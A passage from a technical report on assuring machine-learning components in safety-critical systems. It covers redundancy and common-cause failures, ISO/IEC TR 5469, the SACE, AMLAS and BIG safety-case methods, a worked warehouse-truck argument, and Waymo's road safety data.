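This is nearly 60 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the common failures. To meet the target, each channel could fail on only about 1 in 100,000 demands, so voting would relax the requirement on each channel by a factor of ten instead of 580.

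If just 1 in 580 of a channel's failures affected all three channels, the system would fail about twice as often as the target allows. The 5,200 test demands can't rule this out, because a channel that fails at the permitted rate would fail only about three times during them.

### Where common failures come from

Using different types of sensors reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. Weather can also affect several parts of the car at once. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to occur when the car needs the most room to stop. In the simulated example, detection distances in all three channels were shorter at higher speeds,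 so speed was also a common cause, even though nothing in the car was broken.

Channels can also share equipment. Three detectors that depend on one camera all fail when mud covers its lens, however different their networks are. In the BMW example, radar, lidar and camera have separate channels, but all three need the car's speed and the position of the lane, and they all use the same brakes. For simplicity, the example leaves out errors in speed and lane position, which a real safety case would have to include.

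Training data are a less visible common cause of failure. If developers train all channels on recordings of the same drives, every channel may fail to recognise a type of road user missing from those recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore have developers train each channel on an independent data set and analyse the training tools for errors. This helps, but separate data sets can have the same gaps, such as too few pedestrians pushing bicycles.

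An experiment with conventional software suggests that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are harder than others for programmers, and perhaps for neural networks as well.

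### BMW's hundredfold saving

Werling and colleagues report that redundancy can reduce the data needed for validation by a factor of 100. This comes from a worked example with invented numbers, not from a measurement of BMW's car. Three sensors face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the example estimates the failure probability as

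(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The three sensors' estimated chances of missing a pedestrian are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. With two-out-of-three voting, the chance that at least two miss the pedestrian is about 0.000011, or 1 in 91,000. The developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, instead of 1,000, to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box.

The reduction in trials can be even larger for stricter targets. In another example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving. The developers allow one fatal accident per billion hours from this situation and assume that one collision in ten is fatal, so the system can fail in at most 1 of every 2 million such situations. A black-box test would take about 2 million trials. With three independent channels, the same formulas require about 2,450 trials, roughly 800 times fewer.

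Nearly all of this saving comes from the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose no two of the misses in the pedestrian example happened in the same encounter. By the failure-free rule, those 1,000 encounters show with 95 per cent confidence only that two sensors fail together in fewer than 3 in 1,000 encounters. The much lower figure of 1 in 91,000 depends on the assumption of independence, which is based on the sensors being of different types. The example is presented as a first analysis, which also assumes that the encounters are representative and neglects all other uncertainties in the system, such as those in the brakes.

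Werling and colleagues acknowledge these limits, including how hard it is to estimate how strongly failures depend on each other when the failures are rare. Much of their method models how weather, speed and the behaviour of other vehicles affect several components at once. When they include such effects in their simulation of the partly blocked lane, the first design exceeds its risk budget by a factor of about seven, so they add the limit on speed relative to neighbouring traffic. This is a good use of the method because it led to a safer design.

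The calculation also magnifies errors in its inputs. In a later example with the same number of misses in 1,000 trials, the paper prints failure probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, ten times lower than its formula gives. Voting multiplies these probabilities in pairs, so an engineer who used the printed values would put the system's failure probability a hundred times too low.

The actual BMW system combines voting with a monitor. One channel plans a comfortable drive using all the sensors together, while separate safety checks each use a single type of sensor. If the car violates two or more of the safety limits, it switches to a safe fallback path. The safety argument therefore relies little on the comfort software, which is the most complex, and mostly on the separate checks, which still depend on learned perception. Under ISO 26262, developers can build each of the three channels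 to a lower standard only if each one meets the safety requirement by itself, and uncertain sensors don't meet it.

### Conventional protection that works whatever the AI does

A safety case needs the least evidence about the AI when a conventional device makes every possible output safe. Adelard's examples include software that caps an output, a valve that physically limits the flow, and a robot confined to an area where it can do no damage. Unlike a monitor, these limits work without checking whether the AI is right. But if the AI controls several settings, engineers have to show that every combination is safe, not just every value of each setting.

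A steering limiter, for example, can change the claim about the AI. Werling and colleagues consider a lane-keeping system whose driver has both hands on the wheel. The driver couldn't hold the car against an extreme steering command, so a simple limiter caps the steering without needing to perceive the road. The AI can still let the car drift out of its lane, but the driver can usually correct that. The acceptable rate might then be one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a claim the developers can support with 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. This approach doesn't work for a system that lets drivers look away, because they may not notice the drift.

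Conventional protection can also fail, and the AI affects how often the system needs it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a learned controller moves a robot arm, and a switch cuts the power if the arm reaches the edge of its area. The switch fails 1 time in 10,000. If the controller sends the arm to the edge once a year, the arm will escape about once in 10,000 years, but if it does so once a day, the arm will escape about once in 27 years. The AI evidence therefore still has to support a claim about how often the controller sends the arm to the edge, though that claim is far easier to test than a claim that the controller never makes a dangerous move.

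Even perfect protection against an AI component's errors doesn't justify using AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the developers also have to show that the AI is preferable to conventional alternatives.

European law may give manufacturers another reason to choose conventional protection. Locherer and colleagues explain that from 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. The rule clearly doesn't cover a conventional switch. It applies to components with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define, so it is unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale.

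### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It sorts AI by its role in the system, which determines its usage level, and by how well existing safety standards apply to it. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

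| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions about the system's function | A learned channel that votes for emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | Learned fault diagnosis inside a protection system |
| B1 | Only a development tool, for a function that can make automated decisions | AI that helps to write braking software |
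| B2 | Only a development tool, for a function that can't make automated decisions | AI that helps to write diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make a safety switch act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A music recommender on an isolated computer |

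The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology also needs other methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows which methods would be enough. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in Class I. A stop-sign network belongs in Class II if reviewers accept the kind of evidence that AMLAS produces, and in Class III if they don't. The report compares the risk of each combination of class and usage level only qualitatively.

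Developers can seldom change a neural network's class, but they can change its usage level. A network that controls the brakes by itself is at level A1. If a conventional monitor takes over the safety function, the same network may move to level C. The developers must still show that the new level is correct. In the fog example, a reviewer should ask whether the monitor performs the safety function when it misses so many of the AI's errors.

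ISO and IEC are working on a three-part successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain requirements as well as guidance and examples. They registered the first part as a new project in May 2024. In a project notice titled *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes this part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The part's scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI as a development tool. Voting on the committee draft of the third part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

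## Joining the AI argument to the case for the whole system

A network's usage level describes its role in a system, but a safety case also has to state which claim the evidence about the network supports. An invented example is an electric truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people walk. A camera and a learned detector recognise people up to 15 metres away, and the driving software slows the truck or steers around them. Two conventional devices back this up. A limiter caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and a laser scanner just above the floor triggers the brakes when anything comes within 2 metres of the front. The truck's maker could use the detector's test results to support a claim about images, braking or injuries, but those results are much weaker evidence about injuries than about images.

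### Where AI evidence attaches in SACE

SACE, York's method for whole autonomous systems, provides the safety argument above the level of the detector. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into eight stages, each with its own GSN pattern. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Separate branches below this claim cover operation inside and outside the defined operating context.

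In stage 1, engineers describe what the truck does by itself, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet there. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. In an example from the guidance, an office robot's operating domain includes walls and doors, but laser sensors may not detect translucent ones, so the description must also specify the material. The warehouse might have a similar problem with clear plastic curtains at its loading bay. Engineers don't add AI evidence to the safety case at this stage, but the detector's developers will need the description when they decide which images to collect.

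In Stage 2, engineers identify hazardous scenarios. For each decision the truck makes, they compare the real situation with what the software takes it to be, then work out the outcome of each option. If the software misses a person in the truck's path, the truck will carry on and hit them. Hawkins and colleagues define the hazardous scenario as the truck carrying on while someone is in the way, and treat the software's mistake as only one possible cause. Evidence about a scanner is then relevant too, because a scanner can stop the truck whether or not the detector has found the person. If the hazard were defined as "the detector misses a person", only evidence about the detector could show that the hazard was under control.

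In stage 3, engineers write the safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole system must behave without naming any component. For example, the truck must stop before it reaches a person. The concept can include a reduced operating domain for use after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, for instance, may continue at low speed using its short-range ones, and the truck could continue at 0.5 metres per second if its camera failed.

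The argument about the AI component first joins the system's safety case at stage 4. Engineers break the system's requirements down into tiers and explain why each tier preserves the intent of the one above. When a requirement reaches a learned component, they can switch to AMLAS. The AMLAS argument then sits below the requirement on the detector, several tiers below any claim about people.

In stage 5, engineers justify the design, including its redundancy and monitors. In stage 6, they look for failures that could occur even if the truck met every requirement, by applying guide words such as "part of" and "erroneous but credible" to each component. For the detector, "part of" might mean that it finds a person's body but not the arm reaching into the aisle. "Erroneous but credible" might mean that it places the person a metre to the left. Engineers can also use the detector's test results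 here to see which of these failures actually happen.

Stage 7 covers operation outside the operating domain. The truck has to recognise when it is leaving the domain, often from indirect signs. In one SACE example, a car detects that the rain is too heavy when its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting. If a learned component recognises the boundary, it needs its own AMLAS argument here. Handing control to a person takes time, and Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering.

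Stage 8 is verification, which engineers carry out at each tier. The detector's test results are evidence at the component tier. The SACE pattern allows engineers to support a requirement with evidence from its own tier, claims at the tier below, or both. Claims at the tier below are not enough for the truck, because the driving software could brake too late even if the detector found the person in every image. The maker should also test the finished truck with dummies in its path.

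SACE covers only the period before deployment and one machine at a time. A safety case for a warehouse with ten trucks would also need claims about how the trucks affect one another, such as whether one truck can block another's camera view of a person.

### The contract between the modules

If one company supplies the detector and another builds the truck, each will probably write its own module of the argument. The two modules need a contract that states what the detector's supplier guarantees and under what assumptions. The truck's maker then has to show that those assumptions hold in the truck and that the guarantee is enough to support the claim above it. The assurance company DNV also takes a modular approach in its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*).

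Suppose the supplier guarantees that the detector will find a person in the truck's path, at least 5 metres away, in all but 1 in 200 encounters. An encounter here means that the truck would hit the person if it carried on. The contract might also include these assumptions:

| The detector module assumes | The truck module must show |
|---|---|
| The aisles are lit to at least 100 lux | A light survey, and a sensor that stops the truck before the light falls that low |
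| The lens is clean and 2 metres above the floor | A daily check at the charging station |
| The truck travels at no more than 1.5 metres per second | Tests of the speed limiter |
| The person's head and shoulders are visible | Another safeguard for anyone lying or crouching in an aisle |
| The brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of a detection | Timing tests on the finished truck |

The last row covers what happens after the detector has worked correctly, which is easy to leave out. The units also have to match. The guarantee is per encounter, but the claim about injuries will probably be per hour, so the truck's maker also has to show the number of encounters per hour.

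Contracts can hide circular reasoning. GSN forbids loops, but engineers can easily miss one that runs through two companies' modules. Suppose the truck switches on its headlamps when the detector reports poor visibility. The detector's guarantee then depends on the light, the light depends on the headlamps, and the headlamps depend on the detector. Using a separate light sensor to control the headlamps would break the loop.

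When a bought component can't meet its requirement, Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to change the system's design, redefine the requirements to suit the new design, and keep them traceable to the safe operating concept. If the supplier can guarantee only 1 miss in 50, for example, the truck's maker could fit another scanner. Changing only the number in the contract would leave the claim above it unsupported.

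### When a second leg raises confidence

Engineers who doubt one argument for a claim can add a second, making a two-legged argument. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) describe one for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. One leg relied on indirect evidence such as the quality of the development process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software. Other two-legged arguments combine a mathematical proof with statistical tests, or combine separate teams' assessments of the same evidence.

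Argument legs are separate reasons to believe that a machine will avoid an accident. They differ from redundant channels, which are the machine's separate means of avoiding one. The warehouse truck has both, because each of its protective devices is a channel and has its own argument leg.

If two legs of an argument each give 90 per cent confidence in a claim and are independent, together they give 99 per cent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely, for the same reasons that redundant programs tend to fail together. Even many separate experts can make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that for more than a century, physicists overstated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

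The main benefit of a second leg is that it can rely on different assumptions. Suppose a protection system handles 4,603 demands without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, so the doubt *a* is 0.01. If *p* is the probability that the tests do represent real use, and the engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever they don't, the total doubt is

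*ap* + (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.99, the doubt is about 0.02, twice as much as before. With *p* at 0.9, which may be too high for a set of images, it is about 0.11. More tests of the same kind can reduce *a* almost to zero, but with *p* still at 0.9 the doubt can't fall below 0.10. A leg that doesn't depend on those images can reduce it further, such as the laser scanner's, which makes no assumption about whether the detector's images resemble the warehouse.

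*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a testing leg and a proof leg in detail. The testing leg depends on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, and the proof leg depends on a correct specification. Doubts about the oracle and the specification are related, since someone who misunderstands the specification may also build a faulty oracle. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduced doubt about the safety claim to a third.

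They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even if all its evidence is favourable. As an invented example, suppose an engineer scores every test of a detector with the same program. After a first test, she is 91 per cent sure that the detector is good. That figure allows for a 10 per cent chance that the program is broken and passes everything, in which case the detector is as likely to be bad as good. The detector then gets a perfect score on a very hard second test. If the program works, a good detector would do this only 2 per cent of the time and a bad one never would. If the program is broken, any detector would get a perfect score. The engineer's confidence in the detector should therefore fall from 91 to 57 per cent, because the result makes it much more likely that the program is broken. If she then scored the test by hand and confirmed the result, it would be strong evidence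 that the detector is good.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals occur when real experts judge real systems. Their model also assumes that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, which they call unrealistic. Whether the inputs are representative is often the biggest doubt about a learned component, so their numbers are of little use for estimating how much a second leg would help in such cases. A practical lesson for AI is to use different people, labels and scoring software for each leg.

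### A complete argument for the warehouse truck

The truck's maker could combine the two legs of the argument as follows. The scanner sits just above the floor, so it detects people by their legs. It can miss a worker who leans over the aisle from a step beside it.

- **Top claim:** The truck is acceptably safe for carrying pallets in this warehouse. *(Context: "acceptably safe" means that the truck meets its injury targets and that the remaining risks are ALARP.)*
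  - **Hazard claim:** The truck hits a person at most once per million hours of driving.
    - **Speed-and-scanner leg:** The truck stops before it reaches anyone the scanner can see, in all but 1 in 2 million encounters.
      - **Evidence:** the scanner maker's failure analysis; 300 trials with leg-sized targets; tests of the speed limiter.
    - **Detection leg:** The truck detects a person and stops in time in all but 1 in 200 encounters, whether or not the scanner can see them.
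      - **Evidence:** 600 staged encounters with people on steps and 600 with people on foot, all without a miss; an audit of the detector's data; the light survey and lens checks.
    - **Procedures:** People enter the truck's path outside the scanner's view at most once per 10,000 hours, because the warehouse bans steps in the aisles while trucks are running.
      - **Evidence:** video of 30,000 hours of driving that shows no such case.
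    - **Shared assumptions:** A fully loaded truck brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. *(Evidence: brake tests.)* Barriers stop anyone from stepping out less than 2 metres ahead of the truck. *(Evidence: site inspection.)* Encounters happen about once an hour. *(Evidence: counts from the detector's log.)*
  - **Other hazard claims:** falling loads, crushed hands and battery fires. *(Undeveloped.)*
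  - **ALARP claim:** No further safety measure is reasonably practicable. *(Undeveloped.)*

In a million hours, the truck has about a million encounters. Almost all of them are with people the scanner can see, and at 1 failure in 2 million encounters the truck may hit 0.5 of them. Another 100 encounters are with people the scanner can't see. The detector may miss 1 in 200 of these, which adds 0.5 and brings the total to the permitted 1.

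The evidence about the detector has three roles in this argument. For people the scanner can see, it is **one of two legs**. The calculation doesn't count it there, but it guards against a mistake in the scanner's leg. If the scanner failed 100 times as often as its maker calculated, the truck would hit 50 people in a million hours without the detector and about 0.25 with it, provided the scanner and detector failed independently.

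For people on steps, the detector's evidence is the only support, so any doubt about its test images is also a doubt about whether the truck will hit these people. The maker therefore needs a separate set of 600 encounters with people on steps. If only 60 of the staged encounters involved a step, they would support a miss rate no better than 1 in 20 for these people, and the truck could hit five of them in a million hours.

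The detector's log is also **backing for an assumption**. It supports the estimate of one encounter an hour, which is part of a claim that rests mainly on the scanner and brakes. This role requires much less accuracy. If the detector overlooked one person in ten while counting, the true rate would be 1.11 encounters an hour. The number of people hit in a million hours would rise only from 1 to about 1.06, because the rate of encounters with people on steps comes from the video, not the log. But if the detector misses everyone in one dark aisle, its log will show nobody walking there, so someone should count by hand for a few days to check.

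### Removing the evidence piece by piece

A reviewer can test the structure of an argument by deleting one piece of evidence at a time. The figures below give the number of people the truck could hit in a million hours, based only on the remaining evidence.

| Evidence removed | What still stands | People hit per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | The hazard claim | 1 |
| Tests of the detector, or the checks of light and lens | Protection for people the scanner can see | About 100 |
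| Failure analysis and trials of the scanner | The detection leg | About 5,000 |
| Tests of the speed limiter | Neither leg | No useful limit |
| Video review of the ban on steps | Both legs, but people on steps may be ten times as common | 5.5 |
| Brake tests | Neither leg | No useful limit |
| Inspection of the barriers | Both legs, except for people who step out too close | Unknown |
| Encounter counts | Claims per encounter, but no rate per hour | Unknown |

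The row for the video review is based on the assumption that people stood on steps once per 1,000 hours before the ban. Without the video, nobody knows whether the ban changed that rate. A written procedure is weak evidence of what people do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes intensive-care nurses who, when an emergency can't wait, sometimes give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription that the standard procedure requires. Warehouse workers in a hurry may also have reasons to stand on a step despite the ban.

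No single figure measures the effect of removing the data audit. The 1,200 staged encounters would remain, but a reader would have less reason to believe that they resemble encounters in the warehouse, or that the developers kept them separate from the training data.

The speed limiter also belongs among the shared assumptions, which is the least obvious result. Its tests appear only under the speed-and-scanner leg, but the detector's contract also assumes a speed of at most 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the truck stops in 1.2 metres. If the motor could drive it at 3 metres per second, it would need 3.9 metres to stop. A person 2 metres away would trigger the scanner correctly, but the truck would still hit them at 2.4 metres per second. Because the two legs share a limiter and brakes, they are less diverse than they may appear in the diagram.

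The table also shows where to improve the design. Without the detector's evidence, the hazard claim fails by a factor of 100, entirely because of people on steps. Adding a scanner at chest height would detect most of them. If it detected all of them as reliably as the floor scanner detects legs, the hazard claim would hold even if the detector missed its target, and doubts about the test images would matter much less. A regulator applying the ALARP test would ask why the maker hadn't fitted one.

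### Ethical and social claims in the BIG argument

The argument so far assumes a definition of "acceptably safe". SACE leaves that definition to others, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the people who judge a risk acceptable often don't bear it. In the warehouse, the owner benefits from cheaper transport, while the workers may get hurt.

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument adds ethical and social claims above the technical ones. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means the argument weighs safety against other concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means a reader can trace how the ethical, social and technical claims connect. "Grounded" means the argument keeps established safety practices, such as starting from hazards and matching effort to risk.

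The highest module is an ethics argument, supported by one or more system arguments based on SACE. AMLAS supplies the arguments for models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models have their own module. The ethics argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy and be just. Transparency supports all four. The justice module combines the others in the claim that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. It also includes the claims that no group bears an unacceptable combination of these, such as risk without benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

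These claims could change the warehouse argument. If the owner pays workers for each item they pick, the ban on steps would cost them money and give them a reason to ignore it. The ethics argument should include that cost, and the owner could respond by changing the pay or buying the chest-height scanner. The detector's camera also records the workers all day, so the owner has to justify what happens to the video.

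An experiment by York researchers with a learned model for sepsis treatment shows how a concern about patients can lead to a change in the model. A sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can harm a patient. Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers changed the training objective to penalise large dose changes and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. The new model recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases. This is a clear improvement in one hazardous behaviour, but the rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would do better.

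The obvious objection to BIG is its size. Habli and colleagues themselves say that BIG reveals how complex the reasoning is and how much evidence the reasoning needs. A company that struggles to defend 1 in 200 for its detector would also have to defend claims about inequality, probably with different experts. A longer argument also gives reviewers more to read, and the Nimrod's reviewers overlooked problems even in a safety case with no ethics module.

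It is also hard to say what evidence would support the ethical claims. Engineers can count missed people, but "fairly distributed" has no agreed measure. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. They suggest a structured process for working with the people affected. Researchers have applied it to a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has to monitor someone who is partly undressed, and a support team can check on it remotely, so the designers have to weigh the user's privacy against their safety. The process can identify such conflicts, but someone still has to resolve them, and a safety regulator may have no authority over questions of pay or privacy.

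BIG is largely untested in practice. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems, and most of their examples illustrate one part of the argument at a time. SACE, AMLAS and BIG share several authors at York, so how easily they fit together is not independent evidence that they work.

Even if the safety case leaves out the ethical claims, somebody still has to decide that one person hit per million hours is acceptable. A small version of BIG seems more workable for a warehouse. The owner could write a page on who benefits from the trucks, who bears the risk, and how the workers took part in setting the target. They could attach it to the context element that defines "acceptably safe", where a reviewer could challenge it like any other part of the argument.

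## Keeping the case valid after deployment

The warehouse truck's safety case allows for one person hit per million hours. If the owner hires more workers and every kind of encounter becomes twice as common, the truck may hit two people in that time, even though nobody has changed the truck or its software and every test report in the safety case is still accurate.

Any safety case can go out of date this way, but a learned component adds to the problem. It learned from pictures taken at a particular time, and road authorities may have introduced new temporary signs since then. Developers also retrain models much more often than they redesign brakes. A company whose cars do well in one district will soon send them to others. The requirements for the stop-sign detector allowed one miss per 1,000 miles, based on an estimate of 200 signs over that distance. In a suburb with 600 signs per 1,000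 miles, an equally accurate detector could miss three.

### Installing and monitoring the model in AMLAS stage 6

AMLAS deals with deployment in stage 6, which developers repeat after every update. As Paterson and colleagues describe it, developers first list their deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries, the model's likely inputs, and how the system will detect that it has left its operating domain. They then check that the real platform matches the list, run integration tests and fill in the last argument pattern.

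In the stop-sign example, the car's computer matches the list but needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the software library the developers used for training. The conversion stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the model in the car isn't quite the one the assurance team verified. If the car ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5, a box that scored 0.51 before the conversion might now score 0.49 and be ignored. The developers therefore rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware.

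The argument pattern needs support for three claims: that differences between the assumed and actual platforms cause no harm, that integration testing shows the installation works, and that the developers will deal acceptably with any assumption that proves false during operation. Developers can collect evidence for the first two before launch, but the third is about what a company will do years later, so a reviewer should ask who will watch the data and whether they have the authority to take cars off the road.

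Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its safety requirements while the system runs. When the component falls short, the system needs a way to recover, such as switching to another component or mode. The right response depends on the risk. For example, a car might slow down after a few erratic traffic sign readings but pull over if mud blocks its camera.

Recognising an erroneous output is the hard part, since the car has no labelled answer to compare it with. Later frames sometimes reveal an error. If the detector first reports a sign at 30 metres, the sign was almost certainly there at 80 metres too, so software can count the earlier frames as misses. This method can't catch a sign that the detector never reports. Paterson and colleagues list developing monitoring mechanisms among the open questions.

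Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves wrong. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. A new hazard emerged during deployment when the system classified cases correctly but marked too little of the tissue. A test of classification accuracy would have scored these cases as successes. The developers had to re-evaluate their hazard analysis.

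### Safety performance indicators

Under UL 4600, the safety case standard for autonomous products, developers define safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. Some indicators measure whether the vehicle behaves safely, while others check whether an assumption still holds or whether field data look as expected. A breach means that a claim may be false, so someone has to investigate even if no accident has happened.

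Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 199 of every 200 stop signs in time for a comfortable stop. At 30 mph such a stop takes about 45 metres, so the developers count a sign as late if the detector hasn't reported it by the time the car is 50 metres away. They take the signs from a map so that signs the detector never reports also count. The fleet passes 20,000 mapped signs a week. The claim allows 1 in 200 of them, or 100, to be late, but the developers' tests suggest 1 in 400, or 50.

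With a threshold of 75, a fleet with the expected rate causes a false alarm in fewer than 1 week in 1,000, while a fleet at the limit exceeds the threshold in more than 99 weeks out of 100. A threshold of 100 would be too high, because a fleet at the limit would exceed it in only about half of all weeks. A threshold of 60 would be too low, because a fleet with the expected rate would exceed it by chance about once every three months, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is false that often.

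These figures assume that late detections are independent. But a bush that has grown over one sign on a busy street could cause 40 late detections in a week, so the developers need a count for each sign as well as the total.

A breach should first lead to a temporary restriction. If the cars slow to 20 mph near mapped signs, they need only 20 metres to stop, which makes late detections much less dangerous. The developers then look for the cause. If the sign is overgrown, they might collect more images of half-hidden signs and ask the council to cut the bush. If the cause is low winter sun, they may have to revise the robustness requirement and retrain the model. The easiest response is to raise the threshold to 110, but that weakens the claim, so the change should get as much review as the original claim.

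Another indicator could track stop signs per 1,000 miles, which would reveal the move to the suburb even if the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Neither indicator covers a road worker's hand-held sign, so people also have to review a sample of the video.

### Waymo's safety case and its record on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis have a long public record that can be compared with their safety case, whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. On its safety data page, Waymo says it breaks down hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the claims and evidence before it deploys a system. It evaluates every new release with methods that cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The safety case includes a separate analysis of whether this approval process is appropriate, and the road data later serve as a check on both. A 2023 white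 paper added a Case Credibility Assessment for judging the safety case.

The data page doesn't include the argument or any counter-arguments that Waymo's reviewers recorded, so it doesn't show which doubts the company considered or how it answered them.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles.

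| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the places where Waymo drives most. For both groups, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

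Police don't hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, which is still large. The result for serious injuries is less precise than it looks because it comes from about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time, and three such cases could double the count.

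Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004 per cent of the distance that Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today. This is a weak objection to the injury results, because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes and miles in the sample, not on the sample's share of all driving. Another objection is that a driverless taxi has one fewer person to injure and is sometimes empty. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that crashes in which airbags deploy show a similar reduction.

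Koopman and Widen criticise reliance on net risk in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (SCSC). They also consider legal, ethical and equity questions and conformance with industry standards. A lower total risk can hide new harm to a particular group. Waymo's figures don't show such a shift towards pedestrians, whose injury crashes were 93 per cent below the human rate. But the average does hide large differences between crash types, with vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes 96 per cent lower at intersections and only 48 per cent lower for rear-end collisions.

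The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful and competent driver. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a stricter comparison with people driving the newest cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Those drivers weren't all careful either, but the result suggests that older human-driven cars explain little of the difference.

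| Claim | Support from the fleet data |
|---|---|
| Waymo's cars have injured people less often per mile than average drivers on similar streets | Strong |
| They are in fewer fatal crashes | Too few miles so far |
| The latest software is as safe as earlier versions | Little, because the main figures pool all versions |
| The cars are safe on freeways or in snow | Almost none |
| The cars are free of unreasonable risk | Partial, because this also depends on analysis and testing before release |

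For fatal crashes, the failure-free rule requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo's total would fall just short even if nobody had died. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles.

The same rule shows that the fleet's record provides little evidence about a new release. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that the release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so that might take about a month. Showing that the release matches the fleet's record would take about 270 million miles, as far as the fleet has ever driven. Waymo therefore has to approve each release on other evidence.

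### Which evidence survives an update

After a change to the model, developers carry out an impact analysis, tracing the change through the safety case to find which evidence it affects. Suppose they retrain the stop-sign detector with 5,000 extra images of fog and leave the camera and the rest of the car alone.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and component requirements | Carry over if the car's use hasn't changed |
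| Data audit | Carries over for the old images; developers audit the new ones and check the balance of the whole set again |
| Development log | Needs a new entry |
| Verification results, robustness proofs and calibration | Developers redo all of them, because any parameter may have changed |
| Integration tests on the car's computer | Developers redo them with the converted model |
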